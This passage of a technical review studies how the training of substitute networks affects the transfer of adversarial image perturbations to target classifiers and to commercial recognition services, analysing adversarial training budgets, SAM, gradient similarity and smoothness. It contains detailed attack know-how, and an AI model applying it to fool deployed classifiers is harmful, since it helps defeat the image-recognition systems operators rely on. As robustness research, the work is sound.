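The average over the eight convolutional targets rises from 43.2% to 72.6% and then falls to 57.4%. On DenseNet-121 and NASNetLarge, the substitute with a training budget of 1 does worse than the ordinary substitute. The larger budget works better against the two transformers, by a wide margin for CLIP.

The best training budget also depends on the attack's loss function. When Springer and colleagues used cross-entropy, the usual training loss, the averages over the convolutional targets were 12.8%, 53.5% and 61.2%, and a budget of 1 was better than 0.1 on six of the eight targets. Testing only these three substitutes with cross-entropy would have shown only a rise.

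A second experiment covers all ten substitutes. The researchers altered each of 990 starting images until the substitute's representation of it, in the layer before the output, was similar to that of one of ten other images. They then measured the cosine similarity between the target's representations of the two images. A high value means the perturbation changed what the target computes internally, not only its final answer. Some of the results are below.

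| Target | 0 | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASNetLarge | 0.356 | 0.452 | 0.541 | 0.482 | 0.437 | 0.315 | 0.271 |
| ResNet-50 V2 | 0.284 | 0.379 | 0.497 | 0.510 | 0.484 | 0.380 | 0.321 |
| ViT | 0.066 | 0.109 | 0.195 | 0.206 | 0.203 | 0.120 | 0.086 |
| CLIP | 0.529 | 0.550 | 0.585 | 0.606 | 0.613 | 0.581 | 0.566 |

The columns are training budgets. Only the changes within each row are meaningful, because unrelated images may already have similar representations in one network and not in another. Similarity peaks at a budget of 0.1 for seven of the eight convolutional targets, and between 0.25 and 1 for the four transformers in this experiment. At a budget of 5, similarity is still higher than with the ordinary substitute for all four transformers, but not for seven of the convolutional targets.

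Each training budget has only one network, so the experiment cannot measure variation between seeds. Chance is unlikely to explain gains of 30 points or a curve that bends the same way on a dozen targets, but it could easily shift the peak from one budget to the next.

### How the best training budget moves

Zhang and colleagues repeated the sweep with untargeted attacks and three seeds per training budget. They used seven L2 budgets from 0.01 to 1 on CIFAR-10 and seven from 0.05 to 5 on ImageNette. On both datasets, transfer rose at small training budgets and fell at large ones. The best training budget depended on both the dataset and the budget of the transfer attack.

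The difference in image size alone should cause some difference between the datasets' results. Spread evenly, an L2 perturbation of 0.1 changes each pixel value in a CIFAR-10 image by about 0.46 of an 8-bit intensity step, seven times as much as in a 224 × 224 image. A training budget that works on one dataset is therefore a poor guide for the other.

The next table compares ordinary training with one of the adversarial training settings, averaged over the four targets for each dataset.

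| Attack budget | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, adversarial | ImageNette, ordinary | ImageNette, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 55.2% | 57.0% | 11.3% | 16.6% |
| 8/255 | 81.1% | 86.9% | 27.1% | 58.1% |
| 16/255 | 93.8% | 96.8% | 59.1% | 97.1% |

On ImageNette, the gain from adversarial training grows from 5 points at 4/255 to 38 points at 16/255. On CIFAR-10, the gain in points is small at every budget, partly because the ordinary substitute's rate is already so high at the larger ones. The effect there is clearer in the odds of success, which adversarial training multiplies by about 1.1 at 4/255 and about 2 at 16/255. The gain grows more sharply for targeted attacks on ImageNette. The average rate barely differs between the two substitutes at 4/255, but at 16/255 it is 33% for the ordinary one and 89% for the adversarially trained one.

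Zhang and colleagues' joint rate probably contributes to this pattern, because a weak attack fails more often on a robust substitute. A difference in clean accuracy is an unlikely cause, since the adversarially trained and ordinary CIFAR-10 substitutes were within 0.1 points of each other.

Tests on three commercial image-recognition services show both sides of the curve. These tests used adversarial examples from the ImageNette substitutes, and the figures are untargeted success rates.

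| Service | Attack budget | Ordinary | Training budget 1 | Training budget 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8/255 | 9.4% | 9.6% | 7.8% |
| Baidu | 8/255 | 30.0% | 38.2% | 22.2% |
| Alibaba | 8/255 | 18.6% | 35.0% | 15.6% |
| Amazon | 16/255 | 13.4% | 24.0% | 16.0% |
| Baidu | 16/255 | 53.8% | 60.4% | 53.4% |
| Alibaba | 16/255 | 52.2% | 82.6% | 60.0% |

A training budget of 1 gives the highest rate in every row. At an attack strength of 8/255, the substitute with a training budget of 5 is worse than the ordinary one on all three services. At 16/255, it is better on two of them and about level on the third. A substitute can therefore be trained with a larger budget and still do better than the ordinary one when the attack is stronger.

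The usual explanation for the fall in transfer is that a strongly robust network is insensitive to many of the brittle patterns that ordinary targets use, so its gradients are less useful for attacking them.

### What slight adversarial training costs

Gubri and colleagues included slight adversarial training in their comparison of ResNet-50 substitutes at 4/255. On ImageNet, it raised the average success rate over ten targets from 17.8% to 49.7%, but took four times as much compute as ordinary training. SAM with a large radius did about as well with half as much compute as slight adversarial training.

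On CIFAR-10, slight adversarial training improved transfer much less for the compute it used. It reached 62.5%, compared with 56.1% for ordinary training, and took eight times the compute. Early stopping reached 70.2% and SAM reached 85.5%, both with much less compute. Gubri and colleagues tuned SAM more carefully than adversarial training, but a better training budget would have to add 23 points to match SAM.

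The training compute matters only to an attacker who trains the substitute. The robust ImageNet networks that Springer and colleagues used are free to download, so they may be more practical for an attacker with little compute than an unpublished SAM network, which the attacker would have to train.

### Two studies from 2025

In December 2025, *Defense That Attacks* reported that adversarial examples transfer better to both ordinary and robust targets when the substitute is adversarially trained. Its networks were adversarially trained on ImageNet with an L∞ budget of 2/255. The training method processed each batch four times and saved compute by using gradients from the same backward pass to update both the weights and the perturbation.

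The transfer attack combined momentum with integrated gradients and had a budget of 16/255. Integrated gradients average the network's gradients over copies of the image that range from nearly black to full brightness. Each cell of the table gives target accuracy averaged over 32 pairs of networks, so lower values mean more transfer. The clean accuracies are averaged over the individual targets.

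| | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 78.3% | 64.3% |
| Examples from ordinary substitutes | 32.88% | 48.09% |
| Examples from adversarially trained substitutes | 26.58% | 13.16% |

The paper emphasizes the 13.16% and concludes that robust networks are especially vulnerable to attacks from one another. Part of the difference between the columns comes from the robust targets' lower clean accuracy. Examples from robust substitutes reduce accuracy by about the same amount on both kinds of target, 52 points on the ordinary ones and 51 on the robust ones. The targets differ much more in the row for ordinary substitutes, whose examples reduce accuracy by 45 points on ordinary targets and only 16 on robust ones.

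Robust substitutes have a well-established advantage against robust targets, where they did better in all 32 pairs. With the four substitute architectures treated as the sample, the average advantage is 34.9 ± 7.9 points (95% interval). Against ordinary targets, it is only 6.3 ± 6.1 points. Robust substitutes did better in 27 of those 32 pairs, and three of the five exceptions were attacks on a larger network from the substitute's own family. For instance, examples from the ordinary EfficientNet-B0 cut EfficientNet-B7's accuracy to 14.35%, while those from the robust version cut it to 22.90%.

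The ordinary substitutes also used downloaded weights, whereas the researchers trained the robust convolutional networks themselves without extra augmentation. If the downloaded networks were trained with Mixup, label smoothing or a similar method, that alone could explain a 6-point gain on ordinary targets, but it could hardly explain a 35-point gain on robust ones.

A month earlier, *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* found no consistent correlation between a substitute's robustness and how well its adversarial examples transferred, but it sampled ten of 68 defended CIFAR-10 networks, too few to rule out a moderate correlation. The paper also compared defended substitutes with undefended ones, on far more targets. It used nine attacks, with budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The table gives the average rise in the targets'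 error rate over their error on clean images, in percentage points.

| Targets | Undefended substitutes | Least robust defended | Median defended | Most robust defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 71.4 | 14.7 | 20.9 | 22.2 |
| CIFAR-10, defended | 2.5 | 7.2 | 9.0 | 8.3 |
| ImageNet, undefended | 33.2 | 5.4 | 8.2 | 7.8 |
| ImageNet, defended | 1.7 | 3.4 | 4.2 | 4.4 |

The defended substitutes were much worse against undefended targets, the opposite of what *Defense That Attacks* found. The CIFAR-10 averages make them look better than they did under most attacks, because one of the nine attacks is LGV, whose extra training may remove some of the substitute's robustness, as the authors suggest. With the most robust CIFAR-10 substitute, LGV raised the error of undefended targets by 89.5 points, while the other eight attacks raised it by about 14 points on average.

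### What could reconcile them

The missing correlation within the robust group is consistent with that group's advantage over ordinary substitutes, because transfer can rise and then fall as robustness increases. In the results of Springer and colleagues, training budgets of 0.1 and 1 both did better than ordinary training on the convolutional average (72.6% and 57.4%, against 43.2%), but the more robust of the two networks was the worse substitute. The ten-network ranking also used only defended targets, so it does not show how robust substitutes perform against ordinary targets.

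The two studies agree that robust substitutes do better against robust targets, at least for the training budgets they tried. Springer and colleagues attacked targets adversarially trained at an L2 budget of 3 and found that success increased with the substitute's robustness. In a more controlled test, Zhang and colleagues varied the training of ResNet-18 substitutes and attacked VGG-16 targets on CIFAR-10. Against a target trained with a budget of 0.05, examples from an ordinary substitute succeeded 22.5% of the time, compared with 69.6% for examples from a substitute trained in the same way as the target.

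The attack budget probably explains part of the remaining disagreement about ordinary targets. *Defense That Attacks* used a budget of 16/255, far more than its robust substitutes could withstand, since a direct PGD attack at 5/255 already reduced their accuracy to between 4% and 8%. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* attacked defended networks from RobustBench at the budgets RobustBench uses to test their robustness, so many of the attacks would have failed on the substitute itself. Zhang and colleagues' experiments support this explanation. As the attack budget rose, adversarial training helped the same substitute more, and a heavily trained substitute went from worse than an ordinary one to as good or better. Wang and colleagues' 2026 result, in which a robust transformer was a far better substitute than an ordinary ResNet-50, also comes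 from an attack with a large budget.

These results show that the attack budget matters, but it may not explain the whole gap between the studies. On ImageNet, robust substitutes were about 6 points better than ordinary ones in one study and at least 25 points worse in the other. The studies also used different attacks and substitute architectures. Retesting the networks from *Defense That Attacks* at 4/255 would show how much of the reversal comes from the budget, and would need no new training.

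The effect of the training budget is harder to judge. RobustBench tests its ImageNet networks at 4/255, and many of them were probably trained at about that budget, twice the 2/255 used in *Defense That Attacks*. Its CIFAR-10 networks are tested at 8/255, which allows an L2 norm of up to 1.74, beyond the largest budget in the CIFAR-10 sweep by Zhang and colleagues. The RobustBench networks may lie on the falling side of the curve, while those in *Defense That Attacks* lie nearer the peak. However, neither 2025 study varied only the training budget, and the sweeps that did used L2 budgets, which do not convert directly to L∞ ones. Settling this would require training one architecture at several L∞ budgets, say 0.5/255, 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, with several seeds each, and attacking both ordinary and robust targets at 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255.

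## Explaining the rates by smoothness and gradient similarity

SAM improves transfer and CutMix reduces it, although both raise clean accuracy. Much of the difference may come from how little the substitute's gradients change as the attacker perturbs the image and how closely they align with the target's gradients. An experimenter can measure both properties and report them beside the transfer rates.

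### Measuring gradient similarity

Gradient similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two networks' input gradients on the same image. For a substitute *F* and a target *G*, it is

$$S(x,y) = \frac{\nabla_x \ell_F(x,y) \cdot \nabla_x \ell_G(x,y)}{\lVert\nabla_x \ell_F(x,y)\rVert_2 \, \lVert\nabla_x \ell_G(x,y)\rVert_2}$$

The experimenter computes both gradients on a clean test image, flattens each into a vector, and divides their dot product by the product of their lengths. This cosine is 1 when the gradients point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Averaging it over several hundred images gives one figure for each pair of networks. Small values can still be meaningful in high dimensions, because two random directions in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero.

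Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, showed why the cosine should matter. If the target's loss is roughly linear near the image, an attacker with an L2 budget ε moves a distance ε along the substitute's gradient and raises the target's loss by

$$\Delta\ell \approx \varepsilon\,\lVert\nabla_x \ell_G\rVert_2 \, S(x,y)$$

Using the target's own gradient would raise the target's loss by ε‖∇ₓℓ_G‖₂, so the cosine between the two gradients is the fraction of that increase that the transfer attack achieves. For an L∞ attack, which uses only the signs of the substitute's gradient, the corresponding fraction is the dot product of the target's gradient with those signs, divided by the L1 norm of the target's gradient. Papers usually report the ordinary cosine even when their attacks use an L∞ budget.

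The length of the target's gradient is another of the three measures Demontis and colleagues propose. It helps explain why some targets are easier to fool than others, but it cannot explain differences between substitutes tested on the same target.

### Measuring smoothness

Sharpness is calculated from the Hessian of the loss with respect to the weights, and smoothness from the Hessian with respect to the image. The largest eigenvalue of the image Hessian, σ, is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves upward most, so a smooth substitute has a small σ.

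For a CIFAR-10 image, the Hessian has about 9.4 million entries, and for an image of 224 × 224 pixels about 23 billion. Power iteration avoids computing them all. The experimenter starts with a random direction *v* of length 1 and estimates the product of the Hessian and *v* from two gradients:

$$Hv \approx \frac{\nabla_x \ell(x + hv) - \nabla_x \ell(x)}{h}$$

They rescale the result to length 1, use it as the new *v*, and repeat until *v* settles. The length of *Hv* is then the largest eigenvalue magnitude, and the sign of *v* · *Hv* shows whether the loss bends upward or downward. *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* also estimates curvature from differences between gradients and averages the result over a random subset of test images.

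The step size *h* can affect the measured value of σ. Networks such as ResNet-18 are piecewise linear until they convert class scores to probabilities, so their gradients jump where two linear pieces meet. Exact second derivatives miss these jumps, but an estimate made with a finite step includes any that the step crosses. Values of σ are therefore comparable only when computed in the same way.

Measurements at clean images can also miss what happens along the attack's path. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment* (2023) fine-tunes a substitute so that its predictions match another network's, which improves transfer. The loss gradient became shorter on clean images, images with random noise and images altered by PGD, with the largest drop on the PGD images.

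The third measure from Demontis and colleagues is the variability of the loss, computed by training the substitute several times on different samples of the same kind of data and taking the variance of its loss at a given image. If the loss surface changes a lot between samples, an attack may climb a peak that exists in only one network. Demontis and colleagues use this to explain why strongly regularized models, whose loss varies less, typically make better substitutes. Their experiments used classifiers much smaller than a ResNet, such as networks with two hidden layers of 50 neurons that distinguished handwritten 8s from 9s. Zhang and colleagues connect variability to smoothness, arguing that a smoother loss has fewer and wider peaks within the budget. Measuring σ takes less compute than measuring variability because it needs only one trained network.

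### Why alignment is not enough

Suppose an image has only two pixel values, *a* and *b*, both starting at 0, and the attacker has an L2 budget of 1. The target's loss is *a*, and the target misclassifies the image once its loss exceeds 0.8. The substitute's loss is

$$\ell_F = a + k\,ab, \qquad \nabla \ell_F = (1 + kb,\; ka)$$

At the starting point, both networks have the gradient (1, 0), so the cosine between their gradients is 1 for every *k*. The Hessian of the substitute's loss has eigenvalues *k* and −*k*, so a larger *k* makes the substitute's gradient turn faster as the image moves.

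An attack with many small steps will find the point within the budget where the substitute's loss is highest. That point is about (0.87, 0.50) when *k* = 1, which fools the target, and about (0.73, 0.68) when *k* = 10, which does not. The attack raises the more curved substitute's loss to 5.7, and the smoother one's to only 1.3, but on the more curved substitute it uses much of its budget to change *b*, which has no effect on the target.

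A single step along the initial gradient would have reached (1, 0) and fooled the target with either substitute, so the bend is harmful here only because the attack follows it. Smoothness alone is not enough. A substitute with loss *b* has no curvature, but attacking it leads to (0, 1), where the target's loss is still zero. The target's curvature also matters. If its loss were *a* − *a*²/2, the gradients would still match at the start, but the loss could never exceed 0.5, however the attacker trained the substitute.

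### A lower bound on transfer

Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *TRS*, proved a lower bound on the probability of transfer that depends on both quantities. Their version uses a single limit on how fast the gradient can change anywhere in the input space. Zhang and colleagues replaced this limit with the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian over the data. For an untargeted attack with an L2 budget ε, their proof gives

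$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \ge (1-\alpha) - (\gamma_F + \gamma_G) - \frac{\varepsilon(1+\alpha) - c_F(1-\alpha)}{\varepsilon - c_G} - \frac{\varepsilon(1-\alpha)}{\varepsilon - c_G}\sqrt{2 - 2S_{\min}}$$

"Transfer" here means that both networks classify the clean image correctly and the altered one wrongly, as in the joint rate. The bound requires *c*_G to be below ε. Its terms are:

- 1 − α is the attack's guaranteed success probability on the substitute.
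- γ_F and γ_G are the two networks' error rates on clean images.
- *S*_min is the lowest cosine between their gradients on any image in the data. The square root is the distance between two gradients of length 1 with that cosine, so it shrinks as the gradients align.
- *c*_F and *c*_G describe how far the attack must move along each network's gradient to change its prediction, with an allowance for curvature.

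The last two are

$$c_F = \min_{(x,y)} \frac{\min_{y' \ne y} \ell_F(x+\delta, y') - \ell_F(x,y) - \bar\sigma_F\varepsilon^2/2}{\lVert\nabla_x \ell_F(x,y)\rVert_2}$$

$$c_G = \max_{(x,y)} \frac{\min_{y' \ne y} \ell_G(x+\delta, y') - \ell_G(x,y) + \bar\sigma_G\varepsilon^2/2}{\lVert\nabla_x \ell_G(x,y)\rVert_2}$$

where δ is the perturbation, *y*′ is any wrong label, and σ̄ is the network's largest curvature on any image. A smoother substitute has a smaller σ̄_F and therefore a larger *c*_F, which raises the bound. Curvature enters with the square of the budget, so it matters more as the attacker moves farther.

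The proof first shows that the probability of failed transfer is at most the sum of the probabilities that each of the four conditions for transfer fails. Three of these probabilities are α, γ_F and γ_G, and the fourth is the probability that the target still classifies the altered image correctly. The proof then bounds the fourth, using curvature to limit the error of a linear approximation and the cosine to relate progress along the substitute's gradient to progress along the target's.

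### Is the bound above zero?

The average cosine that Zhang and colleagues measured between ordinarily trained ResNet-18 and VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-10 was 0.141. To give the bound its best chance, suppose that this average is also the lowest cosine on any image, that both networks make no errors on clean images, and that the attack always fools the substitute. The bound is then positive only if

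$$c_F - c_G > \varepsilon\sqrt{2 - 2(0.141)} \approx 1.31\,\varepsilon$$

Under the theorem's conditions, *c*_F cannot exceed ε. Nor can *c*_G be negative if there is even one image for which the target is at least as confident in the true label before the attack as in any wrong label afterward. With the most favorable values, *c*_F = ε and *c*_G = 0, the bound simplifies to

$$1 - \sqrt{2 - 2S_{\min}} = 1 - 1.31 = -0.31$$

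The budget cancels out, so the result is the same at every budget. Since a probability can't be negative, the bound guarantees nothing, although the measured transfer rate between these architectures at 8/255 was 71.4%. Even under these generous assumptions, the bound would be positive only if the cosine exceeded 0.5 on every image. The highest average cosine that Zhang and colleagues report for an ordinary VGG-16 target is 0.219, from a substitute trained with both SAM and Jacobian regularization.

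The bound can still help us choose what to measure, because its derivation shows how misaligned gradients and curvature could each prevent transfer. But the bound cannot show how much either matters in practice, and a higher lower bound does not imply a higher transfer rate, especially when both bounds are below zero.

Yang and colleagues also proved an upper bound on transfer, which falls when the networks are smoother, and used it to argue for smoothness as a defense. This is consistent with the advice to use smooth substitutes, because smoothness mainly keeps the cosine between the networks' gradients close to its value at the clean image throughout the perturbation budget. The attack therefore transfers if the gradients are aligned at the clean image, but not if they are perpendicular there. The defense also smooths the networks under attack, whereas an attacker can smooth only the substitute.

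Their experiments with ensembles of networks on CIFAR-10 show that perpendicular gradients alone provide little protection. Training with only a penalty on gradient similarity left the ensemble with 0.0% accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.01, or about 2.6/255. Adding a penalty on gradient length at the training images raised accuracy to 15.7%, and applying that penalty at the worst point near each image raised it to 50.5%. These attacks used the ensemble's own gradients, so the figures measure robustness rather than transfer from a separate substitute.

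### How well the two quantities predict transfer

For each target and budget, Zhang and colleagues calculated how strongly the transfer rate correlated with smoothness and with gradient similarity across their substitutes. They also fitted a linear regression that used both. The table shows their results for each dataset, averaged over the four targets. A positive correlation with smoothness means that smoother substitutes transferred better.

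| Dataset and attack budget | Correlation with gradient similarity | Correlation with smoothness | Variance explained by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4/255 | 0.89 | 0.51 | 89% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.79 | 0.64 | 85% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 84% |
| ImageNette, 4/255 | 0.82 | 0.47 | 77% |
| ImageNette, 8/255 | 0.79 | 0.53 | 78% |
| ImageNette, 16/255 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 79% |

For individual CIFAR-10 targets, the correlations ranged from 0.59 to 0.92 for gradient similarity and from 0.42 to 0.77 for smoothness. Together the two quantities explained 77% to 92% of the variance. Clean accuracy had correlations near zero, and adding it and the substitute success rate to the regression explained at most 5 more percentage points of the variance.

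As the budget grows, similarity becomes a weaker predictor and smoothness a stronger one. This fits the two-pixel example, in which a bend matters more the farther the image moves. On the ResNet-50 target, similarity alone explains 83% of the variance at 4/255, and adding smoothness raises this to 91%. At 16/255, similarity alone explains 58%, and the two together explain 88%.

*Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* compared checkpoints instead of training methods. For all 25 pairs of substitute and target, the target was less accurate on the altered images at epochs when the two networks' gradients were more similar, with correlations between −0.53 and −0.99. Similarity and transfer both rose sharply after the learning rate dropped at epoch 30. But in many pairs similarity then stayed high while transfer declined, so similarity alone cannot explain the decline.

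Curvature may explain the rest. It had a local minimum at the best epoch for every substitute except MobileNetV2. Without that minimum, similarity should track transfer more closely, and the correlations were stronger for MobileNetV2 (−0.95 to −0.99) than for the other substitutes (−0.53 to −0.84).

The paper's regression explained 68% of the variance in the targets' accuracy after the attack. Part of that may reflect differences between substitute architectures, because the regression included a separate constant for each one, along with similarity, squared similarity and curvature. The regression also pooled all the targets, whereas Zhang and colleagues fitted each one separately, so the paper's lower figure does not mean that similarity and curvature predict the effects of early stopping less well than those of regularization.

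### The trade-off between them

Zhang and colleagues propose that some training methods make a substitute smoother but turn its gradients away from the target's, so whether transfer improves depends on which change has the larger effect. The table gives the average cosine similarity between the gradients of ResNet-18 substitutes and those of an ordinary VGG-16 target on CIFAR-10, along with each method's effect on smoothness.

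| Substitute's training | Gradient similarity | Smoothness compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.141 | |
| Adversarial, small budget | 0.139 | Higher |
| Label smoothing | 0.047 | Higher |
| Mixup | 0.035 | Mostly lower |
| CutMix | 0.036 | Mostly lower |
| Cutout | 0.103 | Mostly lower |
| Input gradient regularization | 0.139 | Much higher |
| Jacobian regularization | 0.185 | Much higher |
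| Explicit gradient regularization | 0.153 | Higher |
| SAM | 0.196 | Higher |

Adversarial training smooths the loss because it penalizes the difference between the loss at the clean image and the highest loss nearby. If the clean image is at a local minimum of the loss, where the gradient is zero, and the training budget is *r*, that difference is approximately

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2 \le r} \ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma r^2$$

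The penalty on curvature grows with the square of the training budget. In the experiments, smoothness improved rapidly at small training budgets and then leveled off, while gradient similarity kept declining. Transfer could therefore rise at first because the gain in smoothness outweighs the small loss of gradient similarity, then fall once there is little smoothness left to gain.

Label smoothing also makes the substitute smoother, but it cuts the average cosine similarity between gradients by two-thirds, which could explain why it reduces transfer. On CIFAR-10, Mixup and CutMix do worse on both smoothness and similarity. On ImageNette, Mixup, CutMix and Cutout have irregular effects on smoothness, but Mixup and CutMix still greatly reduce similarity.

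Input gradient regularization comes closest to changing smoothness alone. The cosine similarity between its gradients and VGG-16's was almost the same as for ordinary training, but its transfer rate to VGG-16 at 8/255 was about 22 points higher. SAM transferred about as well with less smoothness and more similar gradients. This similarity may help explain how SAM's effect on the weights influences an attack on the image. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a SAM network behaves somewhat like an average of many networks, so its gradients align with those of most others, but they call this explanation speculative.

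The trade-off may also explain why adding input gradient regularization to SAM reduced transfer at 4/255. The addition lowered SAM's gradient cosine similarity with VGG-16 from 0.196 to 0.153. The transfer rate to VGG-16 fell from 64.3% to 58.2% at 4/255, where similarity matters most, but rose from 94.1% to 95.5% at 8/255.

This result also shows that training on altered data, such as adversarial images or softened labels, cannot be the only cause of the loss of gradient similarity. Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss to such data, but input gradient regularization lowered SAM's similarity without changing any images or labels.

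Soft labels do not always harm transfer. The alignment method improves transfer by training the substitute on soft labels that are another network's predictions, possibly because these contain information about what that network has learned. Label smoothing instead spreads probability evenly over the wrong classes.

### Limits of the evidence

The correlations do not show that changing smoothness or similarity would change the transfer rate, because each training method changes many properties of a network at once. Zhang and colleagues trained many substitutes, but most came from varying the strength of only nine methods, and the results from five strengths of Mixup, for example, are not independent. Chance is still an unlikely explanation for the fit, because even with only ten independent points, two irrelevant predictors would explain about 22% of the variance on average, far less than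 the regressions did. But much of the fit could come from the contrast between augmentation, which lowers both similarity and transfer, and the other methods.

A better test would be to fit the regression without the substitutes from one training method and then predict their transfer rates. Experimenters could also compare substitutes trained by the same method from different seeds, to see whether those with more similar gradients transfer better.

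Smoothness and gradient similarity also don't explain every comparison. Against a target trained with Mixup, a Mixup substitute had an average cosine similarity of 0.160, compared with 0.038 for an ordinary substitute. But the ordinary substitute's examples fooled a Mixup target 69.3% of the time, compared with 54.4% for the Mixup substitute's. The Mixup substitute's lower smoothness may be responsible, but its much higher similarity should have helped more if similarity were as reliable for these targets as for ordinary ones.

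An attacker can measure smoothness using only the substitute, but measuring gradient similarity requires the target's gradients, so the attacker has to use other networks as stand-ins. Zhang and colleagues compared ResNet-18 networks with one another and argued that the results should extend to other architectures because angles obey the triangle inequality. At the measured angles, the inequality guarantees very little. A cosine of 0.141 corresponds to an angle of about 82°, and if the substitute and the target are each at 82° to the stand-in, the angle between them could be anything from 0° to 164°. Better support for using stand-ins comes from the finding that SAM and Jacobian regularization also improved similarity to the VGG-16 targets, including those trained with augmentation or adversarial examples.

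## Checking whether the ranking holds for other targets

Laboratory targets have usually had ordinary training on the same images as the substitute. A deployed classifier may differ in its training recipe, data and label set. To test whether the ranking of training regimes depends on these differences, the experimenter keeps the adversarial examples fixed and changes the targets.

### Targets trained by other recipes

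Zhang and colleagues trained VGG-16 targets on CIFAR-10 using six methods other than ordinary training and attacked them with ResNet-18 substitutes. The table gives untargeted success rates. In the third column, the substitute had the same kind of training as the target.

| Target's training | Ordinary substitute | Substitute trained like the target | Explicit gradient regularization | SAM and Jacobian regularization |
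|---|---|---|---|---|
| CutMix | 79.5% | 54.6% | 86.9% | 97.6% |
| Mixup | 69.3% | 54.4% | 82.7% | 94.5% |
| Label smoothing | 72.3% | 46.7% | 87.8% | 96.9% |
| Cutout | 76.3% | 79.1% | 87.4% | 97.0% |
| Adversarial, budget 0.01 | 51.3% | 77.0% | 77.1% | 89.2% |
| Adversarial, budget 0.05 | 22.5% | 69.6% | 40.4% | 47.1% |

Training the substitute with the target's recipe weakened the attack for CutMix, Mixup and label smoothing. It made little difference for Cutout, where the untargeted rate rose by 3 points but the targeted rate fell from 38.8% to 32.9%.

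A recipe that makes a network a poor substitute does not make it a robust target. Examples from an ordinary substitute fooled the CutMix target 79.5% of the time, while examples from CutMix substitutes fooled an ordinary VGG-16 at most 60.2% of the time, even at 16/255 and with the mildest CutMix setting.

Adversarially trained targets are the exception, because copying their training recipe helped a great deal, and they also change the ranking. Against the target with a training budget of 0.05, the substitute with the matching recipe beat SAM with Jacobian regularization by 22 points, whereas against an ordinary VGG-16 at 8/255, SAM with Jacobian regularization had reached 96.6% and adversarial training only 82.7%. Zhang and colleagues report that the best substitute for all six targets combined SAM with one of the two penalties on input sensitivity. For the two adversarially trained targets,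 that penalty must have been input gradient regularization, since SAM with Jacobian regularization did worse than the matching substitute on one and worse than input gradient regularization alone (91.2%) on the other.

Among the regimes in the table that do not copy the target, SAM with Jacobian regularization ranks first in every row, followed by explicit gradient regularization and then ordinary training. The rates have no error bars, and the smallest gap between these regimes, 6.7 points on the adversarially trained target with a budget of 0.05, could be partly chance.

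Gradient similarity predicts fairly well which substitute will do best against a given target, but it predicts poorly which target will be easiest to fool. The average cosine between an ordinary substitute's gradients and the target's was 0.131 for an adversarially trained VGG-16 and 0.014 for one trained with label smoothing, yet the substitute's examples transferred much better to the label-smoothed target. One likely reason is that adversarial training makes the target's input gradient smaller, so a step of the same size along it raises the loss less.

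Sharing data with the target may matter more than sharing its augmentation. In 2026, *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* found that transfer rose when two detectors had the same pretraining and training data. Matching the data mattered most under one of the paper's two attacks, while matching the architecture mattered most under the other. Zhang and colleagues' substitutes and targets were all trained on CIFAR-10, so their experiment could not show this effect.

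### How to score a commercial service

Commercial image-recognition services are a harder test, because the experimenter knows neither their architecture nor their training data. They also return a list of labels with confidence scores instead of one class. For a picture of a baseball, Amazon's service returned "Sports" at 91.7%, "Sphere" at 86.7% and "Baseball" at 78.9%, which would count as an error if only the top label were scored.

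Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, dealt with this by listing, for each class *c* and each service, the labels *M*꜀ that they would accept as correct. They chose these by hand from the service's responses to clean images. A response *P*, made up of labels *l* with scores *s*, matches the class if an accepted label scores above a threshold σ:

$$c \text{ matches } P \iff \text{some } (l,s) \in P \text{ has } l \in M_c \text{ and } s > \sigma$$

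They set σ to 50% for Amazon and Google. For Alibaba and Baidu, which attach low scores to many of their labels, they set it to 10%. The misclassification rate is the share of submitted examples whose true class does not match the response. The matching rate is the share for which the class predicted by the substitute does match. Since a response can match both classes, an example can succeed as a targeted attack without succeeding as an untargeted one.

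The hand-made lists can bias both rates. If a list omits acceptable labels, the misclassification rate comes out too high and the matching rate too low. A list that includes labels it shouldn't has the opposite effect.

### A large study that found little effect

Mao and colleagues attacked the four services with examples from 180 combinations of substitute and attack, using 200 images for each of two tasks. One task was to recognize objects from ten ImageNet classes, and the other was to classify faces as male or female, which Google's service did not offer. The main analysis covers 18 kinds of substitute: ResNets of three depths, with and without pretraining, each trained on the original images, on augmented images or with adversarial training. Using nine attacks on each kind and testing the results on four services gave 648 rates for the object task.

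They then used linear regression to estimate how much each choice changed the rates. The table gives the estimates in percentage points, with standard errors, next to the average rate across the services.

| | Objects, misclassified | Objects, matched | Female faces, misclassified | Male faces, misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rate | 14.0% | 6.6% | 6.0% | 6.7% |
| Adversarial training | +1.0 ± 0.5 | +0.7 ± 0.4 | −2.1 ± 0.6 | −1.6 ± 0.5 |
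| Augmentation | +0.4 ± 0.5 | −0.6 ± 0.4 | +0.8 ± 0.6 | +1.0 ± 0.5 |

Mao and colleagues concluded that neither method correlated strongly with transfer, and that finding a good substitute takes trial and error. In the object task, the choice of service alone explained 64.5% of the variance in the misclassification rate. Adding pretraining, augmentation and adversarial training raised this to 65.6%, and adding the choice of attack raised it to 89.9%.

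On faces, a drop of 2.1 points from about 6% is a reduction of roughly a third, though it looks small in percentage points because the rates are low. The standard errors are probably too small because the regression treats every rate as independent, although many come from the same substitute.

### A smaller test that found large effects

Zhang and colleagues ran the same scoring code on three of the services, using examples from their ImageNette substitutes. The table gives untargeted rates at 16/255.

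| Substitute's training | Amazon | Baidu | Alibaba |
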